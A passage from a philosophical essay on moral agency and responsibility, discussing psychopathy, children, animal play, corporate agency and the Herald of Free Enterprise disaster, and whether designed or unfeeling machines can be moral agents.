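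Shoemaker holds that each kind can exist without the others. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may be poor at judging what to do, yet able to feel how much she has hurt a friend. It is then appropriate for the friend to be angry with her, but not to criticise her judgement. People with psychopathy have a character that others can despise, but they lack the empathy that anger calls for. In his summary, Shoemaker says that regret and pride may be fully appropriate for them. Talbert's review of the book, *Responsibility from the Margins* (2016), reports a more qualified view, in which they are not answerable for ignoring other people's interests to the extent that they cannot see those interests as reasons. The two statements are compatible if a man with psychopathy can be answerable for a foolish investment but not for disregarding the person he swindled.

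Shoemaker also thinks that empathic impairments exempt people with high-functioning autism from accountability. This is much less convincing. Someone who doesn't notice that their remark hurt a friend, but is sorry when she explains, has given her what she was demanding when she got angry.

In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong describes a rapid test in which a word such as "murder" normally makes a person's next response more negative. Prisoners who scored low on psychopathy showed this effect. It was much weaker or absent in those who scored high, although they responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. The responses take less than a second, so they are hard to fake. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that people with psychopathy can state moral rules but do not appreciate them, and so are not accountable.

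The evidence supports a real difference, but a missing automatic response to the word "murder" may not show that someone fails to appreciate that murder is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong modelled the test on research into implicit bias, which found that many people who sincerely believe in racial equality have automatic responses that favour one race. We don't usually say that such people fail to appreciate that discrimination is wrong, or that nobody may blame them for discriminating.

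Talbert questions whether anger has to seek acknowledgement. People are angry with torturers and slave-owners who will never admit wrongdoing, and with people who have died. Shoemaker can answer that a hardened torturer still has a dormant capacity for empathy. But a victim who is sure that the torturer will never use it may be just as angry, and her anger looks like a response to the cruelty rather than an attempt to start a conversation. If so, some blame is appropriate even for people without empathy.

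Whether or not Shoemaker is right about anger, he offers the kind of argument that could supply the missing premise. He defends the requirement of empathy by appealing to what an angry person asks of the target, which would be the same if the target were a machine. His argument depends on human emotions, but they are the emotions of the person doing the blaming.

Talbert also reports that, for Shoemaker, empathy can be either coming to see facts about another person's point of view as possible reasons or feeling what the other person feels. A machine might achieve the first without the second, and whether that would be enough depends partly on the dispute over consciousness.

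### Children, and responsibility for fewer things

Simoneau-Gilbert argues that moral agency has several facets and that each develops gradually. Her main argument against a single threshold compares Korsgaard's self-governing agent, who must reflect on principles that apply to everyone, with how children reason. Children between three and nine tend to see hurting someone from another group as closer to breaking a convention than to a universal moral wrong. They regularly reason with abstract moral principles only towards the end of primary school.

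This leaves Korsgaard with three options, according to Simoneau-Gilbert. She could count young children as moral agents, but then reflection would no longer be essential to moral agency. She could admit only older children and adults, but adults still reflect better than older children do, so reflection itself seems to come in degrees. Or she could admit only adults, but she would have to say when in adulthood a person becomes a moral agent.

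These difficulties are real, but they do not refute the idea of a threshold. Midnight is clearly night, even though nobody can say at which minute dusk becomes night. Similarly, an ordinary adult might be clearly above the threshold and a newborn clearly below it, with no definite answer for several years in between.

Simoneau-Gilbert argues, more usefully, that an agent with a lower degree of agency is responsible for fewer things. She is replying to Rowlands, who imagines a pig named Babe who steals turnips, and suggests that if pigs had a little moral agency, we would have to punish her a little. Simoneau-Gilbert borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Shapiro, who thinks it appropriate to hold a four-year-old responsible for hitting his sister, but not for loudly pointing out a disabled stranger, because the boy knows that hitting hurts but has no idea that pointing might. Similarly,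 Babe would not be responsible for stealing the turnips at all, because she does not understand property, but she might be responsible for an unprovoked bite.

Simoneau-Gilbert's account of childhood is attractive and fits the domain rule well, but it replaces one threshold with many. Somebody still has to decide whether the boy understands hitting well enough to be responsible for it, and then decide again about lying, teasing and taking toys.

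She also separates agency from responsibility. In her view, a newborn distressed by another baby's crying already has the lowest degree of moral agency, although nobody can hold it responsible for anything. If a moral agent is something that can be responsible for what it does, the newborn is not one. To that extent, her disagreement with Korsgaard is about how to use the term "moral agent".

### Starting from the practice of blame

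Shoemaker and Simoneau-Gilbert both look at what goes on inside an agent, whereas Behdadi's *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency* looks at what happens between agents. On this approach, a moral agent is anything that takes part in a moral responsibility practice, a social pattern in which participants expect certain conduct from one another, object when they don't get it, and make excuses or amends.

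The idea comes from P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), which also distinguished between excusing and exempting. A man who treads on someone's foot because the bus lurched has an excuse, but he remains within the practice, and people go on expecting him to behave well. A toddler is exempt and so outside the practice, because people don't hold him responsible in the ordinary way for anything.

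Behdadi's test case is play among dogs, wolves and coyotes. A dog invites another to play by crouching on its forelegs in a "play bow". Stronger dogs hold back their bites and sometimes roll over as if losing. If one bites too hard, its partner may stop and cock its head, and the biter often bows again before they resume. Others avoid or chase away animals that keep biting too hard or that bow and then attack, but they are gentler with pups that do the same. Behdadi sees in this play the main elements of human moral practice, including rules, protest, something like apology, and leniency for the young.

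The resemblance is striking, but each element can be explained more simply. A dog may avoid a rough partner because bites hurt, and a second bow may only signal that the biter still wants to play. Behdadi could reply that much human blame is no more complicated. People often snap at a queue-jumper without thinking about principles.

Letting the practice decide who counts as a moral agent has a more basic problem. A slave society may give enslaved people no chance to complain or to answer an accusation, but they are still moral agents. Behdadi's thesis, *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, which applies the approach to AI as well as animals, defines moral agency as the *competence* to take part in such practices. This definition correctly includes enslaved people, since they could take part if others let them. But a competence is a capacity, and Behdadi's own account requires participants to recognise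 and internalise norms, notice when someone breaks them, and respond intelligibly to blame. So the approach still needs a list of capacities, although it sensibly chooses them by asking what the practice requires.

The ethicist Daniel Tigard describes a related choice between treating responsibility as a fact about the agent and treating it as dependent on how people react to the agent. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) propose setting aside whether machines are moral agents and asking how far people *should* include machines in the practices of holding one another responsible, given the benefits and dangers.

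For a hospital deciding how to use a diagnostic system, this may well be the better question. But Behdadi and Munthe acknowledge a difficulty. If useful results were enough to justify holding a machine responsible, they might also justify holding an infant responsible. Most people would object that the infant can't help what it does, which is a fact about the infant. Usefulness can be a good reason to register a machine, insure it or switch it off, but blame also seems to require that the machine deserve it.

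In *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, Behdadi goes further and argues that there is some reason to ascribe a degree of moral agency to every moral patient. But a reason to *treat* something as an agent is not evidence that it is one. Treating a creature as a participant can be a way of respecting it, but people can also respect a newborn without supposing that it is responsible for anything.

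### Why blame and duty need a threshold

A person can blame someone mildly or severely, but must first decide whether to blame at all. Having a duty is even less a matter of degree. Some duties are weightier than others, but a person with 60 percent of the usual capacities either has the whole duty not to kill or does not have it at all.

A threshold also protects equality among those who pass it. Adults differ greatly in how well they understand politics, for example, but each gets one vote. If moral standing rose with every point on the scale, a wise and sensitive person would owe more to others than a dull one, and the dull one could use a low score as an excuse for breaking promises.

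Courts also have to make definite decisions. Sinnott-Armstrong points out that psychopathy is a continuum on which clinicians have agreed a cut-off, but a court must still find a defendant guilty or not guilty. He recommends a finding of not guilty by reason of insanity, followed by secure confinement in a specialised institution. Simoneau-Gilbert accepts that thresholds are useful in criminal law, but objects to them in moral matters because they are arbitrary and hard to locate. But people have to make decisions in private life too. When a four-year-old says something cruel, his mother has to choose between being angry with him and explaining why it was cruel.

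The threshold for counting as a moral agent can vary with the purpose. A licence to drive a car doesn't allow anyone to drive a lorry, although both tests measure some of the same skills. We can reasonably demand more understanding before sending someone to prison than before scolding them, because wrongly imprisoning someone does more damage. Baďurová (2024) takes a compatible view in *Animals and Artificial Intelligence*. She holds that moral agency comes in degrees and kinds, but doubts that it is practical to attribute full agency to animals or AI.

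The most defensible approach is probably to measure capacities by degree and set a separate threshold for each kind of responsibility. Someone could then meet the threshold for answerability but not the one for accountability. This keeps most of what Shoemaker and Simoneau-Gilbert want, and still gives people a way to decide whether to blame someone.

### Whether a designed agent can own its values

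All five rules consider only what an entity can do now, but how it came to be that way may also matter. Gudmunsen discusses an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working academic who loves her work. Her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life, until scientists secretly rewire her to have Ann's values. The two women now have the same capacity profile, yet many philosophers think that Ann is responsible for how she lives and Beth is not, because Beth's values were forced on her.

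A machine whose makers chose its values seems to be in Beth's position from the start. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that robots would not qualify as moral agents even if they had the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. As Gudmunsen explains their view, an agent's choices must come from goals and values that are authentically its own.

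Behdadi and Munthe report the usual reply, which is that nobody chooses their own starting point. A child gets her genes from her parents and many of her opinions from their teaching. If outside origins disqualify machines, they appear to disqualify people too. Some philosophers add that designing a machine differs from what happened to Beth, because the scientists overrode values she already had, while a newly made machine has none to override.

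Gudmunsen tries to find a difference between parents and engineers. Under the proposed condition, "Agentless Sources", an agent does not act autonomously if *another agent's* action is the causal source of what it does. The causal source is the cause with the strongest and most reliable connection to the result. When a woman goes home after work, the source is normally her own decision, because in most circumstances she would have stayed if she had decided to stay. A friend's suggestion that she leave is also a cause, but a less reliable one.

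Children easily meet this condition. Their parents' decision to have them is only loosely connected to what they do thirty years later, and their genes come from evolution and chance, which are not agents. Ordinary upbringing may determine a few habits but not most of what a person does, though being raised in a cult might. Engineers, by contrast, give a system its function and keep adjusting the system until it performs that function. Gudmunsen concludes that every artificial system so far fails the condition, including those made by standard machine learning. A system whose values evolved with little steering from its makers might meet it.

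The condition handles families well, but it gives an awkward result if a freak electrical field, rather than a team of scientists, gives Beth her new values. Gudmunsen accepts that this Beth is autonomous, because no agent was involved. But neither Beth had any say in the change, and both wake up with the same values. If the problem with the scientists' Beth is that her values aren't really hers, it is hard to see how a different cause would make them hers. Gudmunsen also thinks breeders have probably designed dogs, though this is a borderline case. Dogs might then fail the condition while wolves pass it, even though the two play by similar rules.

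Present systems may also differ more in how far they fail than Gudmunsen suggests. Engineers who want a helpful language model will retrain it until it is helpful, so their actions are a very reliable cause of its general helpfulness. They may be a much less reliable cause of what it says about a moral problem that nobody tested. The engineers' surprise at its answer alone would not make it autonomous, because Gudmunsen holds that unintended influence counts as much as intended influence. But much of what a language model does derives from text by millions of people, no one of whom is a reliable cause of anything it says. In that respect, its origins look more like a child's culture than like Beth's operation.

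The objection from design therefore leaves open the possibility that a machine could own its values. It does show that a capacity profile may be incomplete, because if history matters, two entities could have the same profile and differ in whether they are responsible.

### Unified theories that admit machines, and plural ones that exclude them

A unified theory of morality can count machines as moral agents or exclude them, depending on what it requires of an agent. Gudmunsen's account applies one standard to everything. A moral agent must have intentional states such as beliefs and aims, respond adequately to moral reasons, and be autonomous. The account does not require consciousness, so a machine could qualify in principle. Kant's theory is even more unified, and it applies to any rational being. But a theory that traced all morality to *felt* sympathy would be just as unified and would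 exclude anything that felt nothing.

Plural theories also differ from one another. Shoemaker recognises three kinds of responsibility, and excludes from one of them anything that lacks empathy, however well it reasons. Behdadi and Munthe describe two older accounts that each list several conditions. The philosopher Deborah Johnson requires an agent's own beliefs and desires to cause its behaviour, and denies that computers have any. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require only that a system interact with its surroundings, change its own state without direct outside influence, and adapt how it does so based on experience. Many programs could meet those conditions. The two accounts treat computers differently because of the content of their conditions, not the number.

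The number of capacities matters more when an entity lacks one. If moral agency depends on a single capacity, an entity without it is not a moral agent in any sense. If different kinds of responsibility depend on different capacities, an entity can lack one kind and have another. The publisher falsely accused of running subscription scams could then reasonably demand that the business-information company explain why it printed the report without checking it, even if asking the company to feel what it had done would be pointless.

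## Corporations and other institutions as moral agents

If the publisher demands an explanation from the business-information company, an employee will have to write it. The publisher may still want the company's answer and not just the employee's, but this makes sense only if the company has beliefs and aims of its own. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that no group does. He argued that when people say the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, they mean that all or most industrial workers are. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, accepts that the working class may be too loosely organised to be an agent, but thinks that companies, courts and states can be agents in their own right.

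### How a group comes to hold a view of its own

In *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) imagine a small chemicals manufacturer, Acme, that aims to make a profit and to be environmentally responsible. When its directors consider a new product, they ask what would suit Acme's existing aims, not what they would personally like. A director who cares more about rivers than profit may still vote to weaken Acme's environmental policy, because profit is more central to Acme. Employees then carry out the board's decision whether or not they agree with it. Even a board made up entirely of environmentalists might approve a polluting process if junior staff had dropped the cleaner option before the board saw it.

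A group's view can also differ from its members' views when everyone votes sincerely. Suppose the business-information company has a corrections committee whose policy is to withdraw a report if and only if it is both false and damaging. The committee's three members vote on the report about the publisher.

| | Is it false? | Is it damaging? | Should we withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
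| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but majorities vote that the report is false, that it is damaging, and that the company should not withdraw it, which together contradict the policy. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma.

The committee could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and working out the third from those answers. It would then withdraw the report, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Or it could vote only on the third question and keep the report, but it would have trouble explaining that decision to the publisher, since most members think the report is false and most think it is damaging.

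List describes a case in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires a yes to each of three questions. Each judge answers no to a different question, so all three think the defendant is not liable, yet a majority answers yes to every question. If the court bases its verdict on the majority's answers, it finds the defendant liable even though every judge disagrees. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit, co-authors of *Group Agency* (2011), draw on a more general mathematical result, which is that a democratic group cannot always follow the majority on each of several logically connected questions and keep its views consistent.

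This shows that one can't work out a group's view by asking its members about each question separately. It doesn't follow that an extra agent holds that view, since a spreadsheet could apply the committee's rule and nobody would think it had an opinion about the publisher.

### Whether group agents are real

List therefore needs a separate argument that some groups are agents. He defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its goals in light of what it represents. A woman acts this way when she wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes there. Acme does the same when it wants a profit, believes that steel additives will sell, and makes them.

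List argues that treating a firm like Acme as an agent is more than a convenient way to talk about its staff, because social scientists can't otherwise explain what firms and states do. Economists, for example, explain a firm's prices by its pursuit of profit, and theorists of the Cold War treated the United States and the Soviet Union as players with goals and beliefs about each other. If scientists need to attribute a property to something to explain its behavior, List argues, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same kind of reason.

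This argument doesn't make every group an agent. One can explain where the pedestrians on a street walk without ascribing aims to them as a group. Cooperation alone doesn't create a group agent either. Tomasello's two hunters share a plan and think of themselves as "we" while they chase an antelope, but each hunter's intentions can explain the hunt. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts Tomasello's account of such shared intentions with List and Pettit's theory.

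The doubtful step is the claim that social scientists *need* group agents, since they may only find them convenient and could perhaps explain everything in terms of employees if they had the time. But if the price of steel additives collapses, Acme will probably stop making them whoever is on its board, and an explanation that mentioned only the present directors would miss this. I think this makes it reasonable to call Acme an agent. It isn't enough to make Acme responsible for anything, since List accepts that even a thermostat can meet his definition of an intentional agent.

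### The Herald of Free Enterprise

According to List, an agent must meet three further conditions to be fit to be held responsible. It must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and act on those judgements, which he calls moral agency. It must have the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it. And it must control which option it takes. An entity needs to meet all three conditions to be a moral agent in the full sense.

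Pettit and List both discuss the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster. On 6 March 1987 the ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The sea flooded the decks, and the ship capsized within minutes. The disaster killed 193 people, according to the British government's page on the investigation, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (1987).

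According to The Maritime Executive's *Remembering the Herald of Free Enterprise*, the assistant boatswain who should have closed the ferry's doors was asleep in his cabin. UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise* describes how the rest of the system failed to catch his mistake. The chief officer reported nothing to the captain. The captain didn't check, but he was following a system that every captain before him had used and the company's senior captain had approved. The company's standing orders did not mention the doors. Its ferries had left port with their doors open at least five times before. Managers had heard about some of these sailings, but nobody had told the captains of the other ferries.

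Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, blamed three crew members. He also accused the owners, Townsend Thoresen, of "staggering complacency" and a "disease of sloppiness", as the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Blames ‘Sloppiness’ in Ferry Wreck* reports. Yet List writes that the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. The law required a liable individual, so the company's general sloppiness did not count.

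The company seems to meet two of List's conditions easily. Its managers had reports of earlier sailings with open doors, so it had the relevant information. It also had control, since it could have added a line to the standing orders or warned its captains. But it may not have had any procedure for using such reports to judge whether its ferries were unsafe and then issuing new orders. If it didn't, List says, it should never have had permission to run a ferry service.

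Awkwardly, this gives sloppier companies a better excuse. But failing to use an ability is different from lacking it. A company that issued standing orders and approved its captains' systems could evidently turn information into instructions. It didn't do this for the doors, so it looks more like a driver who never checks his mirrors than one who is blind.

### Who is left to blame

List, following Johannes Himmelreich, defines a responsibility gap as a case where something that can act but isn't responsible does harm, nobody else is fully responsible, and a normal human being who had done the same would have been responsible. The ferry company's case seems to fit if the company was not itself responsible. List doesn't infer from this that companies must be responsible. A freak stampede in a town centre may injure many people without anyone having done wrong, and it would be silly to blame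 "the pedestrians" as a body just to have someone to blame.

It is also uncertain how large the responsibility gap was in the ferry case. List supposes, for the sake of argument, that no individual did anything wrong, but the inquiry found that a crewman was asleep, an officer reported nothing, a senior captain approved a bad system, and managers didn't pass on warnings. Their combined blame may be considerable. The disaster is better evidence that the law overlooked something than that some blame remained after counting each person's share.

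List has a more general reason to expect such gaps. Suppose a board of seven votes unanimously to cut safety inspections. No director's vote made a difference, because the motion would have passed without it. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, none of the seven is responsible. Under a better test, a director is responsible if their vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough to pass the motion. Any four votes were enough, and each of those four was needed, so all seven directors share responsibility. But even this test doesn't work for the judges in the contract case, since none of them supported the verdict.

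The judges did accept the rule that produced the verdict, however. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä use facts like this one to argue against group responsibility. They accept that a group's attitudes can differ from its members' attitudes, but point out that the members design the group this way because it suits them. The members' shared purpose becomes the core of the group's values, and the group reflects on those values only through procedures its members gave it. It also acts only through its members' intentional actions, which remain under their control. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that it would be unfair to hold such a dependent agent responsible in its own right.

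This argument is persuasive for a committee of three, but less so for a large company. A deckhand who joins a ferry line does not give it its purpose, and may have no means of changing its standing orders. The argument from design seems weakest in the cases that prompted talk of responsibility gaps. Presumably nobody at Townsend Thoresen designed its sloppiness, which probably grew out of many people's habits. Björnsson and Hess add that a person is no less responsible because events in her brain determine everything she does, provided that her own values and reasoning normally shape those events. They argue that Acme can likewise be responsible for what its staff do at work if its own commitments reliably shape what they do. The comparison is imperfect because employees, unlike brain cells, can choose to leave.

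### Norms, reasons and corporate guilt

Kumar and Campbell find three elements in human morality, and norms are the easiest of these to see in a company. Staff learn codes of conduct and rules against bribery, compliance officers check that people follow them, and managers punish those who don't. A company can also hold itself to rules, for example by paying its suppliers on time when it could get away with paying late.

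Reasoning is also fairly easy to find in institutions. Pettit calls an organisation "conversable" if outsiders can challenge it with moral reasons and get reasons back. The business-information company would be conversable if its corrections committee could withdraw the report because of the publisher's complaint. But an ethics committee gives the company no ability to respond to moral reasons if its findings never change the company's decisions.

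Emotion is much more controversial. Björnsson and Hess argue that a company can have a "moral equivalent" of guilt, meaning something that does what guilt does for human moral agents, though they don't claim that companies have feelings. They identify two main things guilt does for people that might matter for moral agency. It moves them to make amends directly, not merely to avoid punishment, and it keeps their attention on the wrong when other concerns compete for it.

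In Björnsson and Hess's example, a competitor, B-Corp, accuses Acme of polluting a river. After a quick investigation, Acme's board votes to accept responsibility. Acme reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and starts an expensive assessment of the damage so that it can clean up the river. Many employees also become more careful with chemicals without having decided to, and their colleagues encourage this until it becomes normal. Later, a fuller investigation shows that B-Corp caused the pollution and made the accusation to protect itself. Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the findings and considers how to retaliate, which Björnsson and Hess count as the equivalent of indignation.

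Someone might suspect that Acme apologised only to protect its sales. Björnsson and Hess reply that Acme may have adopted its policy of compensating victims partly to protect its image, but that the policy can now take effect whenever Acme finds that it has done harm. Human guilt may also have evolved because it was useful, yet people who feel it can still be sincere. *Corporate Sincerity* proposes a similar test, on which a company's statement is sincere if the values it expresses guide what the company says or does. It would therefore help to know whether Acme also cleans up a spill that no competitor or journalist knows about.

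As LeBar (2019) stresses, Björnsson and Hess have to show that the company itself has these capacities, and not just the people in it. They try to do this by allowing that Acme could show guilt even if every employee privately thought the accusation was mistaken. This is the least convincing part of their account. Most people would call an apology that nobody involved believes insincere, or close to it, even if company policy requires it. Björnsson and Hess could say that the belief belongs to Acme, but a reader who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt that companies have beliefs at all. They accept that some readers will react this way, since they claim only that *if* companies can have beliefs and aims, they can also have the equivalent of guilt.

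Other philosophers think blame requires someone who can feel it. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) describes two such views. Baddorf, like Shoemaker, ties blame to a kind of anger in which a person wants acknowledgement, and holds that a collective can't realise what it has done. Collins requires an agent to have a conscious sense that "I will do wrong", but thinks an organisation can meet this requirement through members who have it.

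Björnsson and Hess consider a related objection, that guilt has to hurt. They reply that pain matters here because it disrupts a person's life and she wants to avoid it, and that a company that has to change its values also goes through disruptive conflict that it wants to avoid. I doubt that this would satisfy many people who lost relatives on the ferry. If they want the company to understand what they have lost, hearing that it was having a difficult reorganisation would not help much.

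Courtenage defends blaming corporations by pointing to everyday practice. People boycott a company that dumps sewage in a river, although they know it has no feelings. But they may boycott it just to stop the dumping, or because they are angry with its directors. The practice shows that people can direct something like blame at a company, not that the company deserves it. Semler's argument that a zombie could be a moral agent would help Courtenage more, because it is meant to show that responsibility doesn't require feeling in anyone.

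Even on Björnsson and Hess's account, many actual companies may not qualify as moral agents. They mention the legal scholar Joel Bakan, who argues that many corporations fit the profile of a psychopath, and they concede that some lack the necessary procedures. They think public anger can still be worthwhile because it can push a company to create those procedures. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues instead that campaigns for corporate responsibility achieve little because they treat companies as moral agents, and that it may be better to pursue their aims through politics.

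### Artificial intelligence made of people

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List proposes that a group agent, such as a company, is a kind of artificial intelligence made of people and procedures instead of electronics. Group agents and machines both receive information from several sources, combine it, update their beliefs and act on their goals. If agency is multiply realisable, someone who accepts that a company can be responsible has no good reason to rule out a responsible machine just because of what it is made of.

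One reply is that a company's moral capacities come from its members, and a machine has no members. The corrections committee can see why a false accusation matters because Ana, Ben and Chloe can. List answers that it makes no difference how a company comes to respond to moral reasons, as long as it does, and that a machine would need a different mechanism. He is right that a machine could be responsible without having members. But because it has none, we can learn little from companies about whether any actual machine is responsible. We know why a company with conscientious staff might respond to a moral complaint, whereas a machine's makers have to show that it can do so without such staff.

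Courtenage separates companies from machines using the difference between limiting someone's options and manipulating their mind. Makers choose the goals of both companies and machines, which he compares to secretly planting desires in someone's mind. Limiting someone's options doesn't by itself remove their responsibility. If a man's enemy has left him able only to rob or slander a neighbour, he may still be to blame if he really wants to do one of them. But he is not to blame if someone has manipulated him so that he cannot conceive of leaving the neighbour alone. Courtenage thinks that a company avoids this problem because its members can choose freely, while a machine usually doesn't avoid it. He makes a possible exception for a machine whose designers specified so little that it had real freedom to form its own aims.

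Hakli and Mäkelä deny that either institutions or robots can be responsible, but they need a different argument for robots, because a robot can work without continuous human control. They imagine a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, grows uncomfortable with killing, rethinks his values and ends up a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could change in this way, because even a robot that learns needs a built-in objective, such as a reward to maximise, to have any motive to act. The robot can't get rid of this objective, which shapes everything it learns, so they conclude that its values aren't authentically its own.

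The usual reply that nobody chooses their own starting point applies here too, since the mercenary presumably still wanted food and comfort after he gave up war. Hakli and Mäkelä say that responsibility depends on the kind of process that produced a desire, but that the process needn't involve another agent. This makes it hard to see why engineering undermines responsibility and evolution doesn't. Gudmunsen's condition about other agents avoids this difficulty.

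Some philosophers suggest a compromise in which a robot bears part of the responsibility as a member of a team of humans and robots. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* rejects this, arguing that something that can't be a moral agent can't be partly responsible either. The possibility still interests philosophers, and the agenda for the University of Oxford conference *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) includes a talk on whether a group of humans and AI systems could be blameworthy.

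### Licensing powerful agents

To prevent responsibility gaps, List proposes that a powerful organisation should get a licence to operate in a high-stakes setting only if it can show that it has procedures for making moral judgements, access to the relevant information and control over its actions. It might also need enough money or insurance to pay fines and compensation. Under this system, Townsend Thoresen would have had to show before operating that a report of open doors would reach somebody with the authority to change the standing orders. A company could still ignore its written procedures, so regulators would have to inspect its conduct as well as its documents.

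List proposes a similar rule for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions on their own. Either the system or its legal representatives would have to be fit to be held responsible, so that nobody could escape liability by saying "the algorithm did it". Where a machine can't be a moral agent, its owners might have to pay for any harm it does even if they were not at fault. The Munich court did something comparable, though no licence was involved, when it treated the false AI summaries as Google's own content. But liability isn't the same as blame, so this part of the proposal may still leave a gap in moral responsibility.

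Being fit for blame would not give a company or a machine the same moral standing as a person. List thinks that a university, for example, needs the right to own buildings and sign contracts, but only because this helps it serve people. In his view, only beings with phenomenal consciousness, or the potential for it, have moral rights for their own sake, and he sees strong reasons to think that companies have neither. A company could therefore be a moral agent without being a moral patient.

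Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring AI to be "moral" is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. This seems right for many uses. A hospital can measure how often a diagnostic program misses a tumour without deciding whether the program can tell right from wrong. List's rule already allows for this, since it lets human representatives take responsibility instead. But Da Silva also argues that transferring responsibility to them can plausibly fill a gap only by applying rules about group responsibility that need their own justification, so AI requires no special rules here.

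Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, similarly argues that the responsibility gap for AI comes down to the older problem of many people contributing to one result. If so, when a diagnostic program harms a patient, investigators should ask the hospital and the manufacturer who had heard of earlier failures and who could have changed the instructions, which are much the same questions the ferry inquiry faced.

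## Whether a machine without feelings can be a moral agent

Suppose a care home has a robot that brings residents their painkillers. It comes when somebody rings, starts its morning round without being called, and changes the order of the round as it learns who wakes early. Floridi and Sanders (2004) call these abilities interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, and argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that they are enough to make the robot an agent.

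Whether the robot has these abilities depends on what they call the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its features an observer considers. A resident who watches only its rounds sees the robot change its habits, but a programmer who reads the code may find one fixed procedure behind every change and so see no adaptability.

To judge the robot morally, an observer chooses something to measure and sets a threshold. If the threshold is a thirty-minute wait for a painkiller, the robot is morally good as long as it is never late, and morally evil if it is late even once. Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality" because it requires no feelings, free will or mental states. It lets animals and organisations count as moral agents too.

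Floridi and Sanders separate accountability, which in their sense only means being the source of something good or bad, from responsibility, which also requires the right intentions. The usual objection is that this account no longer describes moral agency in the ordinary sense. Most people would find it odd to call a robot "evil" for getting stuck behind a laundry trolley. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as open to praise and blame. The meaning of "autonomy" also differs between fields. In computer science it usually means doing complex tasks for long periods without human help, whereas in moral philosophy it means acting on thoughts and motives of one's own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses levels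 of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents.

The complaint is fair, because people who ask whether a machine is a moral agent usually want to know whether it can deserve blame. But the care home's managers also need to be able to say that a robot is harming residents without first deciding whether it has a mind.

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, uses the term "moral factor" for anything that helps to cause a morally significant result or influences how people behave. A speed bump and a traffic officer are both intentional moral factors, because somebody put them there to slow cars down, while a pothole that slows cars is an accidental one. In these terms, Google's false summary was an accidental moral factor in the publisher's loss, and only human beings could be responsible for it.

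Brey reserves the word "agent" for beings that can deliberate about right and wrong and answer for what they do. A driver can argue with a traffic officer but not with a speed bump, which someone would have to rebuild or remove to change what it does. Some future machines might deliberate and explain their decisions, but Brey would call them "quasi-moral agents" because they would still lack free will and the capacity to feel pleasure, pain or blame. The label is useful, but using it assumes that feeling matters to moral agency.

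### Why feeling might be necessary

Véliz uses the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary human duplicate that feels nothing, to argue that a machine without feelings cannot be a moral agent. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep secrets and apologise. Véliz accepts that one can imagine such a creature but denies that it would be a moral agent. On this view, a moral agent has to guide its actions by other people's claims on it, which requires understanding what harm is like for them, and nobody can understand that without some experience of pain. Something that feels nothing also values nothing, since its "values" would only be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights, and so it cannot act for moral reasons.

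Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain. Responding to her reason, on Véliz's account, takes only a general sense of what pleasure and pain are like, just as a man can sympathise with a woman in labour without having given birth.

Véliz makes a claim about knowledge, that a zombie cannot understand pain, and a separate claim about motivation, that it cannot care about pain. A torturer, for example, may understand pain very well and not care about it in the way that matters morally.

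Véliz also warns that if people blame algorithms, the humans who design and use them will escape blame. This is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence about whether a machine can be a moral agent. Blaming one party also need not excuse another. If a manager orders a clerk to lie to a customer, both may be fully to blame.

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma (2009) argues from the purpose of praise and blame, which on this view make sense only as responses to beings that can feel such things as pride and shame. Raffaele Rodogno argues from the meaning of moral words. According to Semler, he holds that nobody can fully grasp the concept "morally wrong" without moral emotions. Rodogno compares a person without them to a blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of the light coming from anything she touches. She could say which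 tomatoes are red and draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw, but she would not grasp why a blue room feels calm, because that depends on what blue looks like.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser have a different worry, that engineers cannot program moral judgement into a robot because morality is not codifiable. They hold that no set of rules would give the right answer in every case to somebody who lacked moral judgement. Ross would probably have agreed about the rules, since he thought that no fixed ranking of duties could be right. Véliz, who shares the worry, imagines a machine programmed never to make people cry. It would then not vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but sooner or later a case would arise that nobody had thought of.

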